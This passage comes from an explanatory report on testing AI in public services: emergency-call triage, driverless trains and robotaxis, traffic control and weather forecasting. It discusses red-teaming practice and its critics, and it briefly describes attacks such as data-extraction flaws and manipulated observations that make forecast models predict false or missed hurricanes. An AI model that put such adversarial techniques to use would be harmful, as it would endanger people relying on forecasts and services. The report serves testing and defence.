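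The "safeguard" field is often more informative than the description of the error. Here the warning worked as specified, but the specification did not cover the suggested level. Singh and colleagues observe that red-teaming in other domains often exposes organisational gaps, so the "safeguard" field could also read "no supervisor on the night shift".

Three grades are enough for most services:

- Critical: the failure could kill or permanently injure someone, and no tested safeguard would reliably prevent it. The service does not release the software, or switches off the affected function.
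- Serious: the same harm is possible but a tested safeguard prevents it, or the harm would be temporary. The owner repairs it by a fixed date.
- Minor: the failure wastes time but has no plausible route to harm. The owner repairs it with the next update.

A fatal failure is no less severe when exposure is low, but exposure helps decide which critical finding to repair first. A minor failure that occurs fifty times an hour also needs a higher grade because it keeps staff from their work.

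A clinician and an operations manager should grade each finding independently before they discuss it. If they disagree, the higher grade applies until they have more evidence. The team should report critical findings without waiting for the final report, and the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the route for reporting them agreed before testing starts.

### Fixing, retesting and reporting

Some flaws are simple to fix. For example, a few lines of ordinary code could stop the call software from lowering its suggestion unless the call-taker confirms the change. When a flaw has no known fix, the service has to add safeguards around the model. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered to fool a classifier, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. If the call software cannot reliably recognise whispered speech, it can at least alert the call-taker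 when it fails.

The retest should begin with the scenario that failed. Since the software failed 14 of 20 runs before, 20 clean runs would show that the repair helped. But the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 5% at the same confidence, the team needs 59 clean runs. Some of these should use variations of the scenario that the developers have not seen, such as a caller who hands the phone to a child.

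The team also has to check that the repair caused no new problem. Majumdar and colleagues advise doing this by running the ordinary test set again and counting the false alarms. The Japan AI Safety Institute also recommends repeating red-teaming after release when the model, its instructions or its surroundings change.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that a report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the system. They also want it to list important risks that the team knowingly left untested. Readers can then address those gaps, for example if they learn that nobody tested calls in Polish.

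Other users of the same software need to know about critical findings too. Sinha and colleagues describe how OpenAI fixed a flaw that let outsiders extract training data, yet Google later released models with the same flaw. The contract should specify who warns other call centres and how soon. A public version of the findings can follow once the flaw is fixed, without details that would help an attacker.

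### The criticism that red-teaming is a show

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look diligent but protect nobody. They examined six exercises on language models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour for only three, and outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

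This evidence covers only what organisers chose to publish about a few early chatbots, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private. Releasing a model after repairs can also be the right decision. Feffer and colleagues want to keep red-teaming, since every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object that a company could say it had red-teamed a model without saying what it had tested or repaired.

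Disclosing the scope partly answers this complaint, because a buyer can see whether the testing included distressed callers or only offensive text. Independent access means the supplier does not choose all of its testers. Majumdar and colleagues would support this access with legal protection for good-faith testers and standard forms for reporting flaws. A duty to retest makes the findings harder to ignore.

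Sinha and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2024 criticism, propose that the organisation define the scope and let testers publish after a waiting period, and that the testers keep to the agreed limits in return.

A supplier could still do all this and release a dangerous product. The EU's financial rules go further by involving a public authority in every stage of the test, including approval of the testers and the safety measures. That would be expensive for small ambulance services, and few of them could find enough qualified testers. A contract can have some of the same effect if it forbids release while a critical finding is open and lets only an outside tester close it. Before signing, the buyer can ask the supplier which earlier red-team findings delayed or changed a release.

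## Testing AI in public transport

Railways already set numerical safety limits, which the EU AI Act does not specify. Under the European standard EN 50126, a railway lists its hazards and sets a tolerable hazard rate, which is how often each hazard may occur. EN 50129, the standard for signalling electronics, links that rate to one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). A tolerable rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour requires SIL 3, and a rate ten times lower requires SIL 4, the strictest. At 10⁻⁷ an hour, a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would have about one dangerous failure every two years.

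The level also determines how engineers must work. They can calculate how often a relay or memory chip will fail at random, but not how many mistakes the programmers made. To limit those mistakes, the standards prescribe methods such as independent review and a written record linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

### Why a learned obstacle detector does not fit

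Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where unexpected obstacles hardly matter. On an open line, a fallen tree or a person may be on the track, so software has to watch for obstacles in place of the driver. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) examine this problem for freight trains with no staff on board in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They point out that the railway standards do not consider functions whose behaviour depends on machine learning.

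Programmers can write exact rules for when the brakes must come on, but not for what every obstacle looks like in pixels, so engineers train a neural network on labelled images instead. A reviewer could check every line of the network's program without discovering that the training images included no fallen trees in snow. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper from the German driverless-train project safe.trAIn, found no safety standard that described how to develop or assure safety-critical machine learning.

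Gleirscher and colleagues note that obstacle-detection results from cars do not transfer directly to trains, because the detection distances differ and a train must determine whether an object is on its own track. A freight train braking at 0.5 m/s² from 120 km/h needs about 1.1 km to stop. At 1 km, a typical high-definition camera with a 30-degree view shows a standing adult as about 11 of its 2 million pixels. Missing that person would barely change the share of pixels classified correctly, so testers should instead count missed obstacles, separately for each distance.

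### Making the detector safe enough

Gleirscher and colleagues set a SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour on how often a detector may report a clear track when an obstacle is present. They chose SIL 3 because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision, so a passenger operator cannot simply adopt the figure. If a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the detector may miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. They conclude from published performance data that a single learned detector cannot meet this limit.

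The proposed remedy is to use redundant modules, each with two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A simple voter treats the track as blocked if either channel reports an obstacle, and reports a fault if the channels disagree for long. With three such modules and another voter, the calculated hazard rate falls below the limit, even if all the sensors are cameras.

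This estimate was calculated for a design, not measured in service. Like the earlier estimate for the call software and the call-taker, it assumes that misses are independent. Fog can hide an obstacle from every camera at once, so more cameras would not help. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence and suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

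Redundancy also causes more false alarms. If each of six channels raises one false alarm every 100 hours, and any channel can stop the train, the train will stop needlessly about every 17 hours. The test plan therefore needs a limit on false stops as well as missed obstacles.

Gleirscher and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem to look for kinds of obstacle that the network cannot recognise. They group obstacle images that the network treats alike into classes, then draw images at random from a large database until every class has appeared. If many images fit no class, they retrain the network and start again. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the images, the expected number of draws is ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx. This is about 519 for 100 equally common classes, but more than 10,000 if one class makes up only 1 image in 10,000. The method cannot find a kind of obstacle that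 is missing from the database.

The software that reacts to the detector can stay simple. Gleirscher and colleagues would certify it under the existing standards, because engineers can specify exactly when it should brake or switch to a degraded mode. The same kind of software can serve as an independent monitor that stops the train if a camera freezes or the train is going too fast to stop within its sensors' range. The monitor cannot help if the detector overlooks a person in clear weather, so the miss-rate test still has to cover that case.

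Restricting the operating conditions reduces what the detector has to do. The calculation by Gleirscher and colleagues applies only up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable failure data for cameras on faster trains. The speed limit must be lower in fog. If the cameras can see 200 metres, and the train brakes at 0.7 m/s² after a two-second delay, it must stay below about 55 km/h to stop within that distance. Testers then have to check that the train measures visibility correctly.

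The data also need requirements. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) examines safe.trAIn's track detector, which marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The paper treats wrong labels, synthetic images and lack of robustness as especially critical. A test plan could have two people independently label a sample of images and set a limit on how often they disagree about distant track. To check the synthetic images, the team can photograph some of the simulated scenes and compare how often the detector misses track in the real and synthetic versions. Robustness tests repeat the same images with rain, low sun and a dirty lens.

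### What the road vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. But a driverless bus can also hit someone when nothing is faulty, for example because low sun blinds its camera. Three newer documents help with such cases.

| Document | What it asks for | Example for a driverless bus |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find conditions in which the vehicle is dangerous without any fault, including foreseeable misuse; reduce the known ones and search for others | Test the bus in low sun, and keep looking for conditions that nobody has listed |
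| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the AI itself, manage its data throughout its life, and show that the trained model meets the requirements | Show that the images include wheelchair users at night, and record what changed at each retraining |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Write a safety case for the whole product and have it independently assessed | Explain why the service is safe enough, including its maintenance and remote staff |

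None of the three sets an acceptable crash rate. UL 4600 is not limited to road vehicles, and Peleska and colleagues judged in earlier work that certifying driverless metros and freight trains on open lines under it would be feasible. A rail operator could use UL 4600 to structure its safety case and take the acceptable crash rate from railway practice.

### From a scenario to a pass criterion

Suppose a driverless bus approaches a stop where another bus is standing, and someone steps out from behind it. Testers first turn this scenario into parameters. They might use five distances at which the person comes into view, from 4 to 25 metres, with four walking speeds, three kinds of person (an adult, a child and a wheelchair user), three light levels, and dry or wet roads. That makes 360 combinations, or 3,600 simulator runs with ten random variations of each.

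The pass criterion depends on how quickly the bus can stop. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², its stopping distance in metres is 0.5v + v²/8, where v is its speed in metres per second. To stop 1 metre short of a person who appears 10 metres ahead, the bus must be going no faster than 24 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would hit the person at about 17 km/h. The bus therefore has to slow down before anyone is visible, and testers who measured only its reaction to people it can see would not find out whether it does.

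For a person who appears 4 metres ahead, the limit falls to 12 km/h. An operator may decide that this is too slow for every stop, and compare the bus with a good human driver instead. Waymo does this in its collision-avoidance tests, where the benchmark is a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. The bus could then have three criteria:

- If the person appears at least 10 metres ahead, the bus stops at least 1 metre short in every run.
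- If the person appears closer, the bus hits nobody whom an attentive driver would have avoided, and any impact is no faster than that driver's.
- If nobody steps out, the bus makes at most one needless emergency stop per 100,000 passes, because hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

Simulation covers many combinations cheaply, but the simulated camera may perform better than the real one. Testers can check this by repeating perhaps 40 of the runs, mostly those the bus only just passed, on a closed track with a moving dummy. If the real bus detects the dummy 0.3 seconds later than in simulation, it travels another 2 metres at 24 km/h, which is twice the safety margin. The team then has to correct the simulator and repeat the runs.

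Supervised driving on real routes shows how often such situations arise and whether the bus slows down when they aren't staged. A safety driver who brakes early may prevent an injury, but then the test doesn't show what the bus would have done. Engineers can replay the recording in the simulator without the driver's braking. To show with 95% confidence that the buses meet the limit on needless stops, they must pass about 300,000 bus stops without stopping needlessly. Five buses that each pass 300 bus stops a day would need 200 days.

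The same steps work for a platform edge, though the braking distance is much longer. A train that enters a station at 50 km/h and brakes at 1 m/s² needs almost 100 metres to stop. Even with a perfect detector, it could not stop in time for a person who steps out 20 metres ahead, so the operator would have to slow the train or install platform doors.

Past crashes provide more test scenarios. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo (2023) presented such reconstructions alongside crash data from its first million miles without a human driver. The reconstructions show that the software avoids some human mistakes, but they cannot reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

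### The robotaxi crash record

Waymo is the main source of evidence on driverless vehicles because other operators publish little or no mileage. The most independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It starts with 977 incidents from all operators, which companies had to report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Companies had to report even scratches, but human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

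Excluding incidents on private property and those with a human driving left 736 crashes, 22% of which were judged serious enough to report. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance.

Waymo's own comparison covers more miles and adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The table's confidence intervals for Waymo are rough estimates, calculated from its crash counts as if the human rates were exact. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, which Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re based on insurance claims.

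| Authors | Miles without a human driver | Human benchmark | Result, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes (60–75%) |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location and, for injury crashes, under-reporting | 82% fewer injury crashes (79–85%); 95% fewer with serious injury or worse (85–99%) |
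| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for newer vehicles with driver assistance | 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims; statistically significant |

The results all show that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human-driven car in the same cities. In a comment that Waymo published, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, described the consistency across locations as a strength. But both crash comparisons rely on mileage that Waymo reports itself, and Teoh and colleagues had to make subjective judgements about which crashes to count.

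Differences in where and when people drive could explain part of the gap between Waymo's and human drivers' crash rates. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no data on miles driven at each speed limit. Waymo's adjustment covers location but not time of day, and none of its cities has much snow. Comparisons with newer vehicles make it less likely that the age of human drivers' cars explains the gap.

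Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because nobody inside can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues, 31 had no occupants. Empty cars are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since their airbags deploy too, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

The reduction varies between cities and kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, though this is based on two crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. Waymo's bigger data set shows 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries.

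Small numbers can also make a result look better than it is. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there, so a car no safer than the average driver would have a 15% chance of none. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

These figures count crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI, a newsletter, looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of a software error. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

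Teoh and colleagues point out that a low crash rate does not make a vehicle safe in every sense, because the human average it is compared with includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo says there are no public data for a similar comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, so a city automating a bus line needs its own drivers' crash and mileage records as the baseline.

The results may not apply to other companies either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. If one type declines much more than crashes overall, its share falls. In the figures from Teoh and colleagues, for example, hitting the vehicle in front accounts for 3% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of the human drivers'. This method can show how driverless cars crash differently, but not whether they crash less,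 because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

Most of Waymo's published figures also combine all its software versions. At 4 million miles a week and its average crash rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, it would have about 21. An increase that large would probably be noticeable within a month, but a smaller one could take much longer to detect.

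### Recalls and the tests that were missing

Some dangerous behaviour rarely leads to a crash and so hardly affects crash rates. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including cars entering construction zones or failing to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill did not advance.

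Waymo recalled its cars over three such problems in 2025 and 2026. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) covers the recall over construction zones and mentions two earlier ones, over stopped school buses and flooded roads. The flood recall affected 3,791 cars and followed an incident in San Antonio. Maxwell describes another flood incident, in which a passenger escaped through a window.

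Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 3,871 cars. Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall report, quoted by Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, states that the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

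The following tests would probably have exposed each problem:

| Problem | Test before release | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Approach a bus from both directions in simulation and on a closed road, with the stop arm half open, children hidden, or other cars driving past | The car stays stopped until the bus's signals allow it to go, in all 2,995 random simulated runs and 59 runs with a real bus |
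| Flooded roads | Vary the depth of water on a road that the map shows as open, by day and night; send flood warnings to the fleet | The car stops before water of unknown depth, and the fleet avoids low-lying roads within five minutes of a warning |
| Freeway construction zones | Combine closed ramps and shifted cones with a second hazard, such as debris or a truck that cuts in | The car never enters a closed lane to avoid the other hazard |

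Testers could have drawn up these scenarios before launch, since state traffic laws cover school buses and cities keep records of flooded roads and construction work. Still, tests are easy to propose after an incident, and Waymo may have run similar ones with other details. Combining a scenario with a second hazard is a less obvious test, but software could pass separate tests for cones and debris and still fail when both appear together.

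Supervised driving alone could easily miss such flaws. If a dangerous situation arises once in 5 million miles, a test fleet that drives 1 million miles has an 82% chance of never encountering it. Waymo's full fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would encounter it almost weekly. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) notes that the company's expansion to 15 US cities also brings new situations. The list of scenarios therefore needs a local review before each launch.

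Operators have to test temporary restrictions too. Jacobs reports one freeway incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving in the affected situations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo then suspended freeway service there and in three other places, and approved the recall on 8 June. Sending supervised cars past closed ramps in each city might have shown in April that the restrictions were too narrow. Waymo's crash comparison would not have revealed the problem, because it excludes freeways.

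### Traffic signals and control rooms

The same kind of independent monitor that oversees a train's obstacle detector can oversee AI that adjusts traffic lights. The monitor switches the junction to a safe state if two conflicting directions get a green light, whatever the AI requests. Ordinary code can also enforce a minimum crossing time, such as 17.5 seconds for a person who walks at 0.8 metres a second over a 14-metre crossing. Testers should send the controller impossible requests, failed sensor readings and out-of-date traffic counts, and check that it returns to a fixed timetable.

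An AI that controls traffic lights can cause harm even within its set limits. If its developers reward it only for moving cars quickly, it may keep pedestrians waiting so long that they cross on red. A simulation of the junction should therefore measure waiting times for pedestrians, buses and ambulances separately. Shadow mode, in which the AI runs without controlling the lights, can then show which timings it would have chosen for real traffic, but not how people would have responded.

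In a rail control room, AI may suggest how to reroute trains after a breakdown. A bad suggestion is more likely to cause delays than a collision, because a system called the interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. During some failures, however, staff authorise train movements by radio without the interlocking's full protection. Testers should replay past disruptions that include such periods and check that the tool detects when the interlocking is out of use and stops suggesting routes that depend on it.

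## Testing AI for emergency calls and disasters

Call-sorting software, hazard forecasts and software that supports decisions during a disaster each need their own test plan, even if one supplier sells all three as a package, because testers have far more cases for some than for others. A large emergency call centre takes hundreds of calls a day, so call-sorting software can be tested on thousands of cases. Testers of a hazard forecast have few extremes to work with, since a town may see only one serious flood in a decade. Decision-support software may never have been used in a disaster at all.

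### The Copenhagen trial

Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether alerts from a machine-learning model help dispatchers on live calls. The model recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. On recordings, the model had already achieved a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%.

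The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. In the control group, the software hid the alert but recorded its time. The researchers then used a national registry to confirm which patients had had a cardiac arrest. They randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654, because most of the alerts were false.

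Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise the arrest, although the model's alert came about 20 seconds sooner. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of the others, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

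The model was almost exactly as accurate on live calls as on recordings. It detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, against 77.5% for the dispatchers. But testing on recordings could not show how dispatchers would respond to an alert. In 22 of the 318 calls, the dispatcher had the alert on screen and still did not recognise the arrest.

Such alerts may still be useful. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model flagged, so recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The calls that were easy for the model were apparently also easy for the dispatchers. A trial would need about 900 confirmed arrests in each group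 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90.5% to 94%. Copenhagen alone would need almost four years to collect them, so several centres would have to run the trial together.

False alerts may explain why dispatchers did not always respond, since fewer than one alert in five was correct. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but also responded to 4,283 false alarms, about 79 for each extra arrest. Many of the patients in those false alarms were getting an ambulance anyway, and Blomberg and colleagues estimate that total ambulance dispatches would have risen by only 2.7%. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its alerts. The trial did not compare alerts with and without reasons, so nobody knows whether reasons would have helped. A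 follow-up could test an alert that suggests a specific question, such as whether the patient's chest is rising.

A test on recordings would also not reveal downtime. The model processed 74.7% of the calls during the trial. If it detects 85% of cardiac arrests when it is running, it would have detected about 64% of all cardiac arrests in the trial, fewer than the dispatchers did. Buyers comparing such a tool with the present service should therefore count unprocessed calls as misses.

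### Newer call systems and the people who use them

Several American cities now use AI on live emergency calls. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that Seattle's fire department had been using it without the public's knowledge. Diverted patients who don't know that software was involved are unlikely to report its mistakes. The service therefore has to look for mistakes itself, for example by taking a random sample of diverted patients and checking hospital and death records for the three days after each call.

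New Orleans restricts its tool much more. According to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), the software answers only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The aim is to filter out repeat calls about the same accident. That circle covers about 12.6 hectares, which in a city centre can hold thousands of people. The critical test is therefore a call from inside the circle about a different emergency, such as a stroke in a nearby flat or a second crash around the corner. Testers should also include callers who mention the crash first and only then say that a passenger has stopped breathing.

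*Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, suggests automatically sending damage reports and questions about the weather to other departments. During a storm, this could divert emergency calls that begin as damage reports. For example, a caller might say that a tree has fallen on a neighbour's house before adding that the neighbour is inside. Testers should build a set of such mixed calls and run them through the system at the call volume expected in a storm, when a wrong diversion matters most because nobody has time to call back.

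Language models can also rate how critical a call is. *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers* tested GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on call transcripts, using a standard clinical scheme that starts with the airway and breathing. The models did well without detailed guidelines and significantly better with well-designed ones. These results are encouraging, but they are the same kind of evidence as the results from Copenhagen's recordings. Clean transcripts contain no misheard words, and the experiment did not measure how call-takers use the ratings.

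A centre needs a separate test to check whether the ratings are equally good for all callers. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, audited eleven language models across languages and offer their method to agencies for use before deployment. A centre can run a simple version of such an audit with matched pairs of calls, which differ only in a detail that should not affect the rating.

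Suppose a centre hires professionals to translate 400 call transcripts into Spanish. The software gives both versions the same urgency in 378 cases, rates the Spanish version lower in 18 and rates it higher in 4. If language made no difference, the 22 mismatches would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur in about 0.4% of tests. The centre should then read the 18 cases to see how many of the lower ratings would have delayed an ambulance. It can repeat the test by changing names, neighbourhoods or dialects. Age is less suitable because chest pain is more worrying at 70 than at 20.

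Written pairs leave out accents and bad phone lines, so native speakers need to record a sample of the pairs. Simulated callers can add more variety. *DispatchMAS* uses language models to play both the caller and the dispatcher, with a clinical classification to keep the scenarios plausible. Testers should first compare a few of these calls with real recordings, as they should with actors' re-enactments.

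### Why average error hides missed extremes

Because point 5(d) of the EU AI Act leaves out general flood and storm forecasts, forecasters mostly have to choose their own tests. They usually measure the average error over the whole map, which extremes hardly affect. Tropical cyclones, for example, occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. Suppose one model has a typical temperature error of 1.5°C on ordinary points and 2°C on the extreme 0.5%, while a second has errors of 1.4°C and 6°C. The second has the lower overall root mean square error (1.46°C against 1.50°C), although its error is three times as large at the extreme points, where people's lives depend on the forecast.

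Developers train many AI weather models to minimise squared error, which adds to the problem. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. These models will therefore tend towards the middle of the possible range and seldom forecast a record.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any it has learned from. They trained three versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another left out the samples that contained cyclones of about Category 3 or above. The third, a control, had the same amount of data removed at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested the models on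 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The models whose training data included strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, although somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms did not, and its forecasts barely went below a central pressure of 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 storms in these data are below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). When a forecast began with a very strong storm, this model predicted that it would weaken. Yet it was about as accurate as the others on global weather and storm tracks, so the usual scores alone would have given no reason to prefer one model to another.

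Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean at a time. The model then showed some skill in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A lack of local disasters in the training data is therefore less serious if the data include disasters of the same physical kind from other places. The experiment covered one model and one kind of hazard, and later models may do better, but testers can use the same design on any model they can retrain. A random split into training and test data is not a substitute, because both parts may contain equally extreme storms, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) notes.

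### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The test used weather from 2020 that broke the record since 1979 for its place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave counts many times. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

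The AI models also tended to get the same events wrong. If a warning centre runs three of them and they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all three were trained on the same past weather.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that comparing these AI models with HRES was unfair. The AI models estimate an average outcome, while HRES produces one possible course of the weather, which may include a record. They instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records over land in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2.

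A statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble cut its share of missed records to 9–16%, which looks as good as the AI's. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often: only 0.72 occurred for each one it predicted, compared with 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. Testers who counted only missed records would not have noticed this difference.

Zhang and colleagues show that a single AI forecast is a poor basis for warning of record-breaking weather, but Wessel and colleagues show that a good AI ensemble can avoid much of the problem, at least for heat in one year. For cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 storms and found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025. However, FGN made peak winds too weak,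 and the physics-based ensemble came closer. An evacuation planner could reasonably use the AI forecast for the storm's path and treat its wind speeds as too low.

None of these comparisons shows how well AI predicts record-breaking rainfall. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because their reference data for it are unreliable, and the other two groups studied heat and cyclones. A flood service therefore has to test AI rainfall forecasts against its own rain gauges.

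### How weather centres use both kinds of model

Weather centres have started running AI models alongside their physics-based ones instead of replacing them. ECMWF began running an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physics-based ensemble in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the aim as combining the strengths of both. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, runs an AI forecast, an AI ensemble and a hybrid. The hybrid combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *NOAA Deploys New AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The first version of NOAA's single AI forecast improved predictions of cyclone tracks but made predictions of their intensity worse.

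The US National Hurricane Center relied heavily on a Google DeepMind AI model to forecast Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the center's first advisory predicted a Category 2 hurricane, when many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias made landfall in Florida as a Category 2 storm, while conventional models had at first pointed towards Louisiana (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). One success is weak evidence, but the forecasters also had the model's record from the 2025 season.

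Hurricane forecasters still blend several models. Dan Brown, their center's head of operations, told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between one run and the next, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Testers can measure this by counting how often a new run would have reversed an evacuation decision. They should also check whether the steadier model was right, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

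Running an AI weather model alongside a physics-based one gives less protection than two independent systems would. Most AI models start from the same processed observations as the physics-based ones, so bad data can cause errors in both. Both can also be updated at the same time. ECMWF upgraded its physics-based and AI systems on the same day in May, and changed how the physics-based model represents heavy rain (ECMWF, 2026). A local flood model that uses both therefore had two inputs change at once, and its operator needed to rerun past floods with the new versions.

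### Manipulated observations

Someone could also alter the observations on purpose. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) showed that small changes to less than 0.1% of the measurements could make Google's GenCast model forecast a hurricane or heatwave that was not coming. Changes could also hide a real one. In one example, altered data made the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina miss New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, the paper's detection methods caught fewer than 3.1% of the changes. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) also found AI weather models highly vulnerable to altered inputs.

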